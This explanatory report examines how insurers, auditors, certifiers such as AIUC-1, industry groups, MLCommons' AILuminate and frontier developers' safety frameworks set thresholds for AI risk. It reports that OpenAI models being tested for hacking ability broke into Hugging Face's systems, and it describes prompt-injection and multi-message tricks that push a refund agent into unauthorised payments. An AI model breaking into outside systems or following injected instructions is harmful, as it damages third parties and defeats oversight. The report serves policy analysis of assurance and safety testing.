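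The Information reported in April 2026 that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS.

Exclusions can spread quickly because insurers copy standard wording. Much of it comes from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that also grades American towns on their building codes. The office introduced standard exclusions for generative AI in 2025, and the one for general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. In July 2026 it confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose cover because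 of an accusation alone.

These figures cover what insurers are allowed to do, whether or not they have done it. AIG, for example, obtained permission for an exclusion but had no plans at the time to use it. State regulators mostly check that insurers can pay their claims and treat customers fairly, so their approval of an exclusion isn't an official finding that AI is too dangerous to insure. CSIS expected the next round of renewals to show whether exclusions would become normal.

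CSIS also illustrates the withdrawal with a table of 14 AI-related losses against eight types of insurance, but the table is weak evidence of a withdrawal. Of the 112 combinations, CSIS counts 13 with cover available, 9 with limited cover and 90 with none unless the customer arranges something special. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, adapted the table from one that the broker Aon published in 2023, before the recent filings. Many of the gaps also have nothing to do with AI. For instance, insurance against employment claims was never meant to pay for patent infringement.

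The new exclusions may change little for catastrophes. Trout notes that ordinary policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payout on any single claim. So businesses were already largely uninsured against an AI disaster. The exclusions matter more for ordinary losses, such as those from a chatbot giving a customer bad advice.

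A few specialists sell AI cover, but CSIS finds that their limits stop at about $25 million to $50 million per customer. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million, and AIUC, which has its own standard for AI agents (AIUC-1), offers up to $50 million. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million in cover by October 2025, far less than the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case.

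Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, comes closest to an evaluation threshold. The insurer and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for a particular system, and the policy pays if the system performs worse. Munich Re examines the system before agreeing to cover it. This works for a narrow task with a countable error rate, such as screening mortgage applications. Such a policy would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, whose worst failures may be ones nobody has thought to measure.

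### The Berliner criteria

To judge whether they can cover a new risk, insurers often use nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five concern whether an insurer can calculate the risk, two whether a market for it can work, and two whether law and society accept it. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
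|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance and at a predictable rate | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell chance failures from built-in ones |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | One fault can affect many customers at once |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and copyright claims can be very large |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses occur to learn from | Records are short and uses vary widely |
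| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Customers know far more about their own systems |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover losses, and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms most |
| Acceptable limits | The policy pays enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Society accepts the cover | Models can produce harmful or biased content |
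| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

CSIS reports the results inconsistently. In its main discussion, AI fails three criteria, struggles with five and passes one. In its list of key judgements, AI fails three, including loss frequency, and struggles with the other six.

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the summary of the original study, identifies maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the insurability criteria that AI risks most clearly fail. The Geneva Association expects AI losses to become frequent enough for insurance in the medium term, so time may solve the lack of data. It also calls its assessment "inherently subjective", so it matters little whether five or six of the other criteria are under strain.

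Maximum possible loss is a problem for insurers because so many businesses use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that would each pay $1 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will rarely see more than 130. If they all come from one fault in a shared model, the insurer might see none for decades and then 10,000 at once. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion at once.

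The argument about average loss is less convincing. CSIS describes a single type of failure that has cost from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's settlement. But the settlement was about copyright, and CSIS's other examples include a deepfake fraud and a defamation claim. Insurers could price these risks separately, as they already do with fire and theft.

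Information asymmetry is probably the hardest of the three to fix. A customer that knows it is a bad risk has more reason to buy cover, a problem called adverse selection. The Geneva Association saw signs of it in a survey of 600 businesses, where those that had suffered severe AI failures wanted insurance most. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, also cited by CSIS, insurers often could not tell whether a customer used AI.

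### When insurance could make frontier AI safer

Trout, who works for AIUC, expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that harm people who aren't the developer's customers. If a chatbot keeps inventing facts, customers stop paying for it, so the developer already has a reason to improve it. Outsiders have no such influence. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CSIS notes that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and so had little leverage over it.

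Developers may take too little care over such risks for several reasons. They are racing one another for customers. Safety research costs money upfront, and competitors can copy the results. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, but the company that takes the risk bears only part of that damage. Start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and a developer that seems vital to the economy may expect the government to rescue it.

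A developer may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes, which economists call being judgment-proof. A company with $5 billion that causes $20 billion of damage can lose only $5 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the other $15 billion. Insurance can correct this by charging the company every year for the full risk. Trout expected this to be the industry's main problem but concluded that it wasn't. Commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have paid themselves in 2025, although several start-ups probably could not. The largest start-ups have become far more valuable since then, which strengthens the conclusion.

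Whether insurers would correct any of these problems depends on how the market is set up. Trout finds that insurers work hardest to prevent losses when a few customers hold very large policies, because a single claim could ruin the insurer. Specialists do better than general insurers. Mutuals, which belong to their own customers, do better still, because the customers keep the savings from fewer accidents. Having one insurer cover the whole industry also helps, since no rival can undercut it after it has paid for safety research. A developer that insures itself through its own subsidiary gets none of these benefits, because the subsidiary shares its parent's blind spots.

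Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the group advising California on frontier AI, that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that owes nothing for an accident has nothing to insure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed later in 2025, doesn't focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million.

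The threshold an insurer would set depends partly on the type of liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer usually has to pay only if it was less careful than is normal in its industry, so an insurer wants every customer to meet that standard but has little reason to raise it. An insurer that covered the whole industry might even prefer a low standard, because a higher one would make more of its customers liable. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so the insurer gains from any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents.

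Few of these conditions exist today, and Trout doesn't expect them to arise without compulsory insurance. Conversations with insurers suggested that a few might cover a frontier developer for catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, or $12 million to $20 million for a $200 million policy. Probably no insurer would sell cover above about $500 million.

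Insurers would also have to know which developers were safer. Schwarcz and Wolff expect them to fall back on size and industry again, because an AI system is even harder to judge than a computer network. Trout accepts that pricing will be crude but thinks insurers could refuse cover to developers that lack particular protections, such as those against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

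This would be a threshold in the full sense, but someone would have to test whether the protections worked. Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate frontier models at all, according to CSIS. Developers had restricted access to some of the most capable models, and the best models scored too highly on public tests for the results to tell them apart, so an insurer would have to rely on someone else's tests.

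## Auditors and certifiers, and who pays them

Insurers that can't test a model themselves usually turn to an auditor or a certifier. An auditor checks whether a company's claims about itself are true. A certifier decides whether a product meets a standard and issues a certificate if it does. Buyers often treat the certificate as the threshold because they can request it in one email, while testing the product could take months.

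A certification scheme involves four jobs: writing the standard, testing the product, deciding whether it passes, and bearing the loss if that decision is wrong. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety does the first three for its crash tests. The insurers that fund it pay many of the claims after a crash, so generous ratings would cost them money. In the payment card scheme, the scanning firm decides who passes, but banks and merchants bear most of the loss from a missed flaw. The merchant also pays the scanning firm, so a firm known for strictness may lose customers.

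One organisation can do several of these jobs well. If it pays for failures, it learns which of its rules don't work and has a reason to fix them. The danger comes when certifiers gain from approving applicants and lose little if they are wrong.

### How an auditor can move the cut-off

An auditor can set a threshold in practice, even when someone else wrote the standard, by deciding what counts as a failure. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent, a system that can act through other software, to answer customers and issue refunds. The standard allows the agent to fail no more than 2% of tests. Testers make 1,000 attempts to trick it into paying refunds it shouldn't. The agent tries to pay 40 times, an employee blocks 30 of those payments, and 8 of the 10 that go through are for less than $50. The failure rate is 4% if the auditor counts every attempted payment, 1% if only completed payments count,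 and 0.2% if only completed payments of $50 or more count, so the agent fails the standard only under the first definition.

| What the auditor counts as a failure | Failures | Rate | Result at a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay | 40 | 4% | Fail |
| The money leaves the shop | 10 | 1% | Pass |
| The shop loses $50 or more | 2 | 0.2% | Pass |

All three definitions are defensible, and the standard's 2% means something different under each.

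The auditor can also change the result through the scope. If the audit covers the agent's conversations but leaves out its payment tool, none of the 40 attempts will appear in the report. The choice of sample matters too. Testers who only type direct requests in English will probably find fewer failures than testers who spread a trick over several messages or hide instructions in an uploaded invoice. (Chance also affects the result, as a later section explains.)

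Financial auditors have had the same freedom for much longer. They have to report misstatements that are material, meaning large or important enough to affect the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. Many came to treat anything below 5% of profit as immaterial, although no law set that figure. In 1999 the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned them not to rely on a percentage alone, because a small misstatement can turn a loss into a profit.

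### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, combines more of the four jobs than most schemes do. AIUC launched in July 2025, planning to offer a standard, audits and insurance together, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* Its co-founders include Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, the former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Kvist expected agents that passed the audit to get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less for a car with airbags.

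The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Each requirement has controls, the specific measures a company can take to meet it. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear counts 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional, depending on what the agent does. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate.

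For example, a company must stop its agent from using tools in unauthorised ways, such as by limiting it to approved functions and capping its transactions. It should also keep a record of what the agent does. Outside experts have to test the agent's use of tools at least every three months. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional.

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Limebear. AIUC first compares the company's existing safeguards with the standard, and the company fixes the gaps. AIUC then subjects the live agent to thousands of adversarial tests based on real incidents, such as Air Canada's chatbot inventing a refund policy. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence.

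The number of tests overstates their variety. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) points out that the total includes many variations on each type of attack, so one trick tried in several languages counts several times. Mindgard sells AI testing services, so it has an interest in persuading companies to test more between audits. But its point is sound, because a large total doesn't show whether the tests fit the agent, and an agent that writes code can fail in very different ways from one that answers the phone.

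A certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC retests the agent every quarter. AIUC also updates the standard quarterly, and a revision in January 2026, for example, added controls for voice agents. This speed is an advantage over legislation. Parliament took five years to formalise the load-line tables of 1885, and ships changed much more slowly than AI agents do. However, two companies certified six months apart may have met different requirements.

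AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while outside auditors check the company's controls, a smaller role than a buyer might assume. AIUC describes this division of work in its *Response to Consultation*, a 2026 submission to financial regulators. The announcement by Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC authorised as an auditor, matches that account. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC and Schellman are in a better position to know.

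The standard is weakest on catastrophic misuse, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The main control there is test results from the underlying model's developer. A company that builds its agent on another firm's model can mostly pass on that firm's results, so the certificate adds little independent evidence. Kvist said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that AIUC had included societal harms because one incident could set back the whole industry, but wanted to keep the cost of checking for them reasonable.

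### A certificate without a published pass mark

No requirement or control in the July 2026 release of the standard includes a numerical pass mark, such as the maximum share of attacks an agent may fail. They set how often to test and review, and they give a 10% change in evaluation performance as an example of a change that someone should approve. The company grades the severity of its own risks and sets the level at which an output needs human review.

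Kvist's reason, given in the interview, is that a hospital and a retailer will accept different risks, so much of the standard is about disclosure. The audit report shows how the agent performed, and the buyer decides whether that is good enough. In the first round of testing, AIUC sometimes finds that up to 25% of attacks of a particular kind succeed against an agent, and fixes can often cut that rate by 90%. That would leave 2.5%, or 25 in every 1,000 attacks. A retailer might accept this if each successful attack costs it a $20 refund, but a hospital probably wouldn't if each one produces dangerous medical advice.

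This makes sense for a buyer who reads the report. But a certificate is either issued or withheld, so someone has to decide whether 2.5% is low enough, and a buyer who looks only at the badge relies on that decision without knowing the cut-off. An average could also hide a serious weakness. If ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests had been spread evenly over the 14 categories, each would have had about 417. An agent that failed a quarter of the tests in one category and none in the others would have had 104 failures, or 1.8% overall.

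AIUC-1 therefore works as a threshold, but the cut-off depends on the judgement of the people who review each agent. Kvist likewise called the decision to stop testing a judgement call that depends on how much assurance buyers want and will pay for. It is also unclear what happens if an agent fails a quarterly retest after receiving its first year's certificate, as Mindgard found no published procedure for this.

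AIUC has also advised public authorities against some numerical thresholds. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that makes recommendations to financial regulators, published draft practices for banks and other financial firms that use AI. AIUC replied in July that the Board should list common factors for judging materiality "while avoiding universal numerical thresholds".

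Materiality here means how much a use of AI matters to a firm's survival, its critical operations or its legal duties, which differs from its meaning in accounting. The advice was therefore about which systems deserve close review, not how many tests a system may fail. It is reasonable for that purpose, because a $1 million payment limit might be minor for a global bank but ruinous for a small lender, and a payment is less dangerous if staff can reverse it.

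AIUC would accept numerical thresholds for individual systems. It wanted each assessment to record its own acceptance criteria and the bank, rather than the assessor, to make the final decision. This also suits AIUC's business, since a bank with no standard number to look up is more likely to pay for expert judgement. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in the reply and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create false confidence across the industry.

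### The conflict of interest

The agent's developer pays for certification. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and had invested in AIUC, suggested a price between five and six figures a year, and Kvist said that was broadly correct.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, objects that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas outside bodies accredit the firms that certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The developer chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where bond issuers pay for the ratings, which helped to inflate them before the 2008 financial crisis.

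AIUC also helps clients fix gaps before it tests the result, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Dattani said in the interview that a client with two or three employees had needed a lot of this help. This help probably makes small companies' agents safer, but it means AIUC tests safeguards it helped design. Accountants call this a self-review threat, because people tend to be less critical of their own work.

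Certified companies also influence the standard. ElevenLabs contributes to the requirements for voice agents. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained a certificate for its own AI system and joined the group of companies that helps shape the standard. The agents of the audit software company Fieldguide (2026) are certified, and its platform also supports AIUC-1 audits. AIUC has good reason to consult companies that build agents, because they know which safeguards are practical, but these companies also have good reason to prefer requirements they already meet.

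The founders reply that insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game", which the credit rating agencies lacked. Dattani said AIUC would act as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for insurers. The insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on those policies, so large losses would leave it with little or nothing. Kvist added that if losses were high, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. In February 2026, ElevenLabs received the first policy tied to the certificate, as AIUC announced in *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026).

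This reply is somewhat persuasive, but would be more so if AIUC paid the claims. Mindgard notes that a licensed insurer pays them, and names Beazley as one partner. AIUC can lose its commission on a $50 million claim, but Dattani did not describe any duty to pay part of the claim itself. AIUC also has no commission to lose when a developer buys the certificate without the insurance.

Suppose a developer pays AIUC $100,000 a year for certification and buys a policy that could earn AIUC another $50,000 in commission. If the testers think there is a 10% chance of a claim large enough to wipe out that commission, issuing the certificate costs AIUC an average of $5,000, while refusing it puts up to $150,000 of yearly income at risk. For a single doubtful agent, the fee is a much stronger incentive than the possible loss. But if AIUC approved 100 such agents, it could expect about ten large claims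 a year, and its insurers would probably leave. The threat of losses is therefore better at preventing a general fall in standards than at preventing one lenient decision.

Kvist told Goldman that independent bodies, rather than Toyota, crash-test cars. The comparison is only partly right, because insurers fund the crash-test institute, whereas the companies AIUC tests pay it for certification. Underwriters Laboratories, another of the founders' examples, is a better precedent. It charges manufacturers for testing, and people still trust its label. A certifier can remain strict while its customers pay it, especially if its reputation is worth more than any one customer.

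An outside professional body could also help stop auditors competing to be lenient, but it is not enough on its own. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that AIUC has partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, the security report that many software buyers ask for, yet Zeltser notes that auditors' promises of a "fast and easy" SOC 2 have damaged its credibility.

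### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on what happens when the audited party pays comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required regular audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board.

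The researchers worked with the board for two years, in 2009 and 2010, on 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half the plants under the old system. For the other 233 they changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, whatever the result.
- Independent engineers measured again at a random sample of the plants.
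- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot and dust). The engineers found that 59% did, which means that at least 52% of plants were over the limit but had passed their audits.

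The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, while the engineers' readings were spread widely on both sides. Poor equipment could not easily explain this, because random errors would have pushed some of the auditors' readings over the limit. It looks as if auditors knew what result the plant needed and wrote down a number that would pass without seeming too good.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were also more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Both groups of plants faced the same legal limit, but plants took it more seriously once they could no longer buy a passing result.

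Random assignment stopped plants from rewarding lenient auditors with more work, central payment meant that an auditor's fee didn't depend on keeping the plant happy, and rechecking made false reports risky. Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed, and any of them might have achieved much less alone.

### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

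AI certifiers have the same incentive, since a developer that dislikes a result can hire a different one next year. This doesn't show that AI auditors falsify results. Gujarat's auditors worked in a market where false reports were normal, and an AI certifier that sells to large banks may have more to lose from a scandal.

Rechecking would probably be the easiest of the reforms to copy. A second tester could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of an agent. Repeating a test is easier with AI than with a plant, because a plant's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. The tester would also need copies of the agent's instructions, tools and data, because changing any of them can change the result.

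Disagreements would be harder to interpret, though. Two engineers who put a probe in the same chimney should get similar readings, but two skilled teams attacking the same agent may find different weaknesses, and the team that finds less isn't necessarily dishonest. A bonus for matching the second team's results could also discourage auditors from trying unusual attacks.

Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. There may be enough for ordinary AI agents as more firms gain accreditation. It would be harder for frontier models, because few organisations can test them well and some of those already work closely with particular developers. Developers would also have to accept the auditor they were assigned. Gujarat's plants had to be audited, but most AI certification is voluntary, apart from anything required by audit laws in states such as California and Illinois (covered in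 a later section).

The researchers could detect the false reports in Gujarat partly because the limit was public. Anyone with the data can look for a suspicious cluster of results just under a known limit. This check isn't possible for AIUC-1, which has no published pass mark. Publishing one would give developers a number to aim for, as the limit did in Gujarat, but it would also make dishonest results easier to spot.

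### Levels of assurance for frontier AI

An audit can also be honest but show very little if the auditor saw only what the company chose to share. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. It defines a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best available. An auditor would check the developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

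| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor could conclude | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if that information is right | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential material and relies less on the company's statements | The company as a whole manages its risks well or badly | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
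| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems and processes | The same, with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to detect serious deception | The company has not misled the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The assurance levels measure how confident an auditor can be in its findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could establish quite firmly that a company's safeguards are poor, so a buyer would be wrong to treat "AAL-2" as a mark of safety. A regulator or insurer setting a safety threshold would have to specify both the result it required and the level of assurance behind it.

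The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters because harm can come from a model that the public never uses. OpenAI's models were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An audit limited to OpenAI's released products could have found nothing wrong with them and missed the danger. An auditor who looked at the whole company would have had reason to ask how it contained the models it was testing.

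Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming results on tests the company picked. This would give auditors more control over the threshold, so it would matter more who paid them. The paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Dattani and Trout, both of AIUC, are among its authors, though they do not necessarily endorse every proposal.

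The proposal closest to Gujarat's rechecks is a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created that board in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the company's accounts while earning slightly more from advising it than from auditing it.

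## Industry groups and developers that set thresholds for themselves

Unlike insurers and auditors, which apply thresholds to other companies' products, the companies in an industry group have to meet the thresholds they write. Any of them can push to weaken a threshold or leave the group.

### Why rivals agree on a threshold

Companies agree to limit themselves partly because an accident at one can lead customers to avoid the whole industry and lawmakers to impose rules on everyone. A shared threshold also makes it harder for a careless company to undercut a careful one.

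Suppose ten similar companies sell the same product, and a serious accident at any of them would cost all ten $50 million each in lost sales. A safeguard costs $1 million a year and cuts a company's yearly chance of causing an accident from 1% to 0.5%. A company that buys it saves an average of 0.5% × $50 million = $250,000 a year, so it won't buy the safeguard if the others don't. If all ten buy it, each saves about $2.5 million a year for its $1 million.

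Every member gains from this agreement, but each would gain more by leaving while the others stayed. A company that drops the safeguard saves $1 million and gives up only $250,000. The group therefore needs a penalty of more than $750,000 a year, such as the loss of customers who buy only from members.

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which followed the 1984 Bhopal disaster, had no penalty in its early years for members that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in a 2000 paper that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. Some companies had probably joined to benefit from the programme's reputation and then done little to improve.

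Members can also weaken a threshold from inside. If everyone has to agree, the group will tend to pick a level that its least willing member already meets. Large companies may instead want a level so expensive to meet that small rivals can't afford it. The threat of regulation can hold a group together without a penalty, but only while the members believe the threat.

### DNA synthesis screening

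Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. In 2009 several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check who their customers were and whether an order matched DNA from a dangerous pathogen.

Competition nearly produced a weaker agreement. Two large suppliers had proposed a fast, cheap, automated check against a fixed list, while a German-led trade association wanted a human expert to examine suspicious matches. The protocol the consortium adopted that November included expert review.

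A screening rule also needs a minimum length, because very short stretches of DNA occur in many harmless organisms. At first the companies screened orders for whole genes, which typically run to hundreds or thousands of base pairs (the paired letters of double-stranded DNA). In October 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance that recommended comparing orders in stretches of 200 base pairs, which ended the period in which companies set the minimum themselves. That length became the usual one in the industry.

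A shorter length catches more but also produces more false alarms, which companies must pay experts to review. In October 2023 the department lowered its recommendation to 50 nucleotides, the single letters of a genetic sequence, and extended it to RNA and single-stranded DNA.

In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that declared they screened their orders. The screening threshold would be 200 nucleotides from April 2025 and would tighten to 50 in October 2026. The government could thus put pressure on suppliers through its grant-holders, much as a fire insurer does through its policyholders, without a law binding the suppliers.

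This arrangement depended on the president, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed that August without a replacement, so suppliers could no longer rely on the October 2026 date. Unless a new framework restores it as a requirement, the 50-nucleotide threshold in late 2026 is still only the voluntary recommendation of 2023. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, and suppliers outside it can avoid the cost of screening.

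### AILuminate and relative grades

The consortium's threshold is a fixed length, whereas MLCommons, an industry body known for its tests of computing speed, grades AI chatbots mostly by comparison with other chatbots. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a system 12,000 hidden prompts across 12 hazard categories. Other AI models then assess how many answers break the benchmark's rules.

The number of violations matters less than how it compares with a reference system's. MLCommons chooses its reference models from the safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table shows how the five grades work with two possible references, one that violates on 2% of prompts and one that violates on 0.5%.

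| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | If the reference violates on 2% | If the reference violates on 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times | Above 6% | Above 1.5% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | Above 3%, up to 6% | Above 0.75%, up to 1.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% | 0.25% to 0.75% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Below 1% | Below 0.25% |
| Excellent | Not relative | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

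A model that violates on 108 of the 12,000 prompts (0.9%) is graded Very Good against the 2% reference, because it has 0.45 times as many violations. The same answers would be graded only Fair if the reference were 0.5%, because the model would then have 1.8 times as many violations as the reference.

A relative threshold has some advantages. Nobody has to decide how many harmful answers are acceptable, and the reference model proves that the standard is achievable. The standard also rises as the reference models improve. But a buyer can't learn from a grade of "Good" how often a chatbot will give a dangerous answer, and an average model would get that grade even if every available model were unsafe.

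Only Excellent has a fixed cut-off, which is fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 responses, or 0.1%. The cut-off for Very Good is half the reference's violation rate. If that rate fell to 0.2%, both cut-offs would be 0.1%, and any system that qualified for Very Good would also qualify for Excellent.

In mid-2026 MLCommons listed version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, with public results in English and French, though it calls that release version 1.1 in its FAQ. It also listed a draft version 0.5 of a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The draft covers only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and MLCommons doesn't name them in the results.

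Developers can use AILuminate to find weaknesses, and buyers can use it to compare products. A developer can practise on a separate public set of 12,000 prompts, but only the hidden test produces a grade it may publish under the MLCommons name. The grade applies to one fixed version of a system, so the system needs a new test if its standing instructions change.

MLCommons calls a grade of Good on its AILuminate benchmark the "minimum acceptable level of safety" for a general-purpose chatbot, but it attaches no consequence to a lower grade and warns buyers not to rely on the benchmark alone. Good would become a threshold in practice if enough buyers refused anything graded lower.

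The benchmark would be a poor threshold for the most capable models. Its prompts are single questions, so it can't detect harm that develops over a long conversation or through an agent's actions. A system that refused every request would also earn an Excellent rating, because the benchmark doesn't measure usefulness.

### What AI developers promised in Seoul

Developers of frontier models mostly set their own thresholds for severe risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

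The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 developers with a published framework, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. Several jurisdictions now require such frameworks by law.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has not turned developers' separate thresholds into one industry threshold. It has published technical reports on how to classify risks, define thresholds and test for dangerous capabilities, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites them. But the Forum's guidance leaves the level of each threshold to the developer. Competition law may also make rivals wary of agreeing to hold products back.

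### One threshold in three frameworks

All three leading developers have a threshold for AI that does AI research. They worry that such a system could improve its successors so quickly that safety work falls behind. Each framework defines two ways to cross the threshold, one based on whether AI can replace researchers and the other on the speed of progress.

Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI's comes from the highest level, Critical, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's comes from the September 2025 version of its framework.

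| Developer | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of 5 | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research |
| OpenAI | An AI agent does research better than human scientists | A new generation of model takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
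| Google DeepMind | A model could replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past |

These thresholds differ more than their similar wording suggests. Anthropic explains doubling with an example in which developers use 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a total gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled in speed if that gain takes one year. At OpenAI's fivefold speed, the gain in one year would be 9⁵, or about 59,000 times.

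A developer whose progress tripled in speed would cross Anthropic's threshold but not the speed test for OpenAI's Critical level. It would be unclear whether the developer had crossed Google DeepMind's threshold, which uses the word "substantially" without giving a number. OpenAI also has a lower level, High, for models that help its researchers as much as a capable assistant would.

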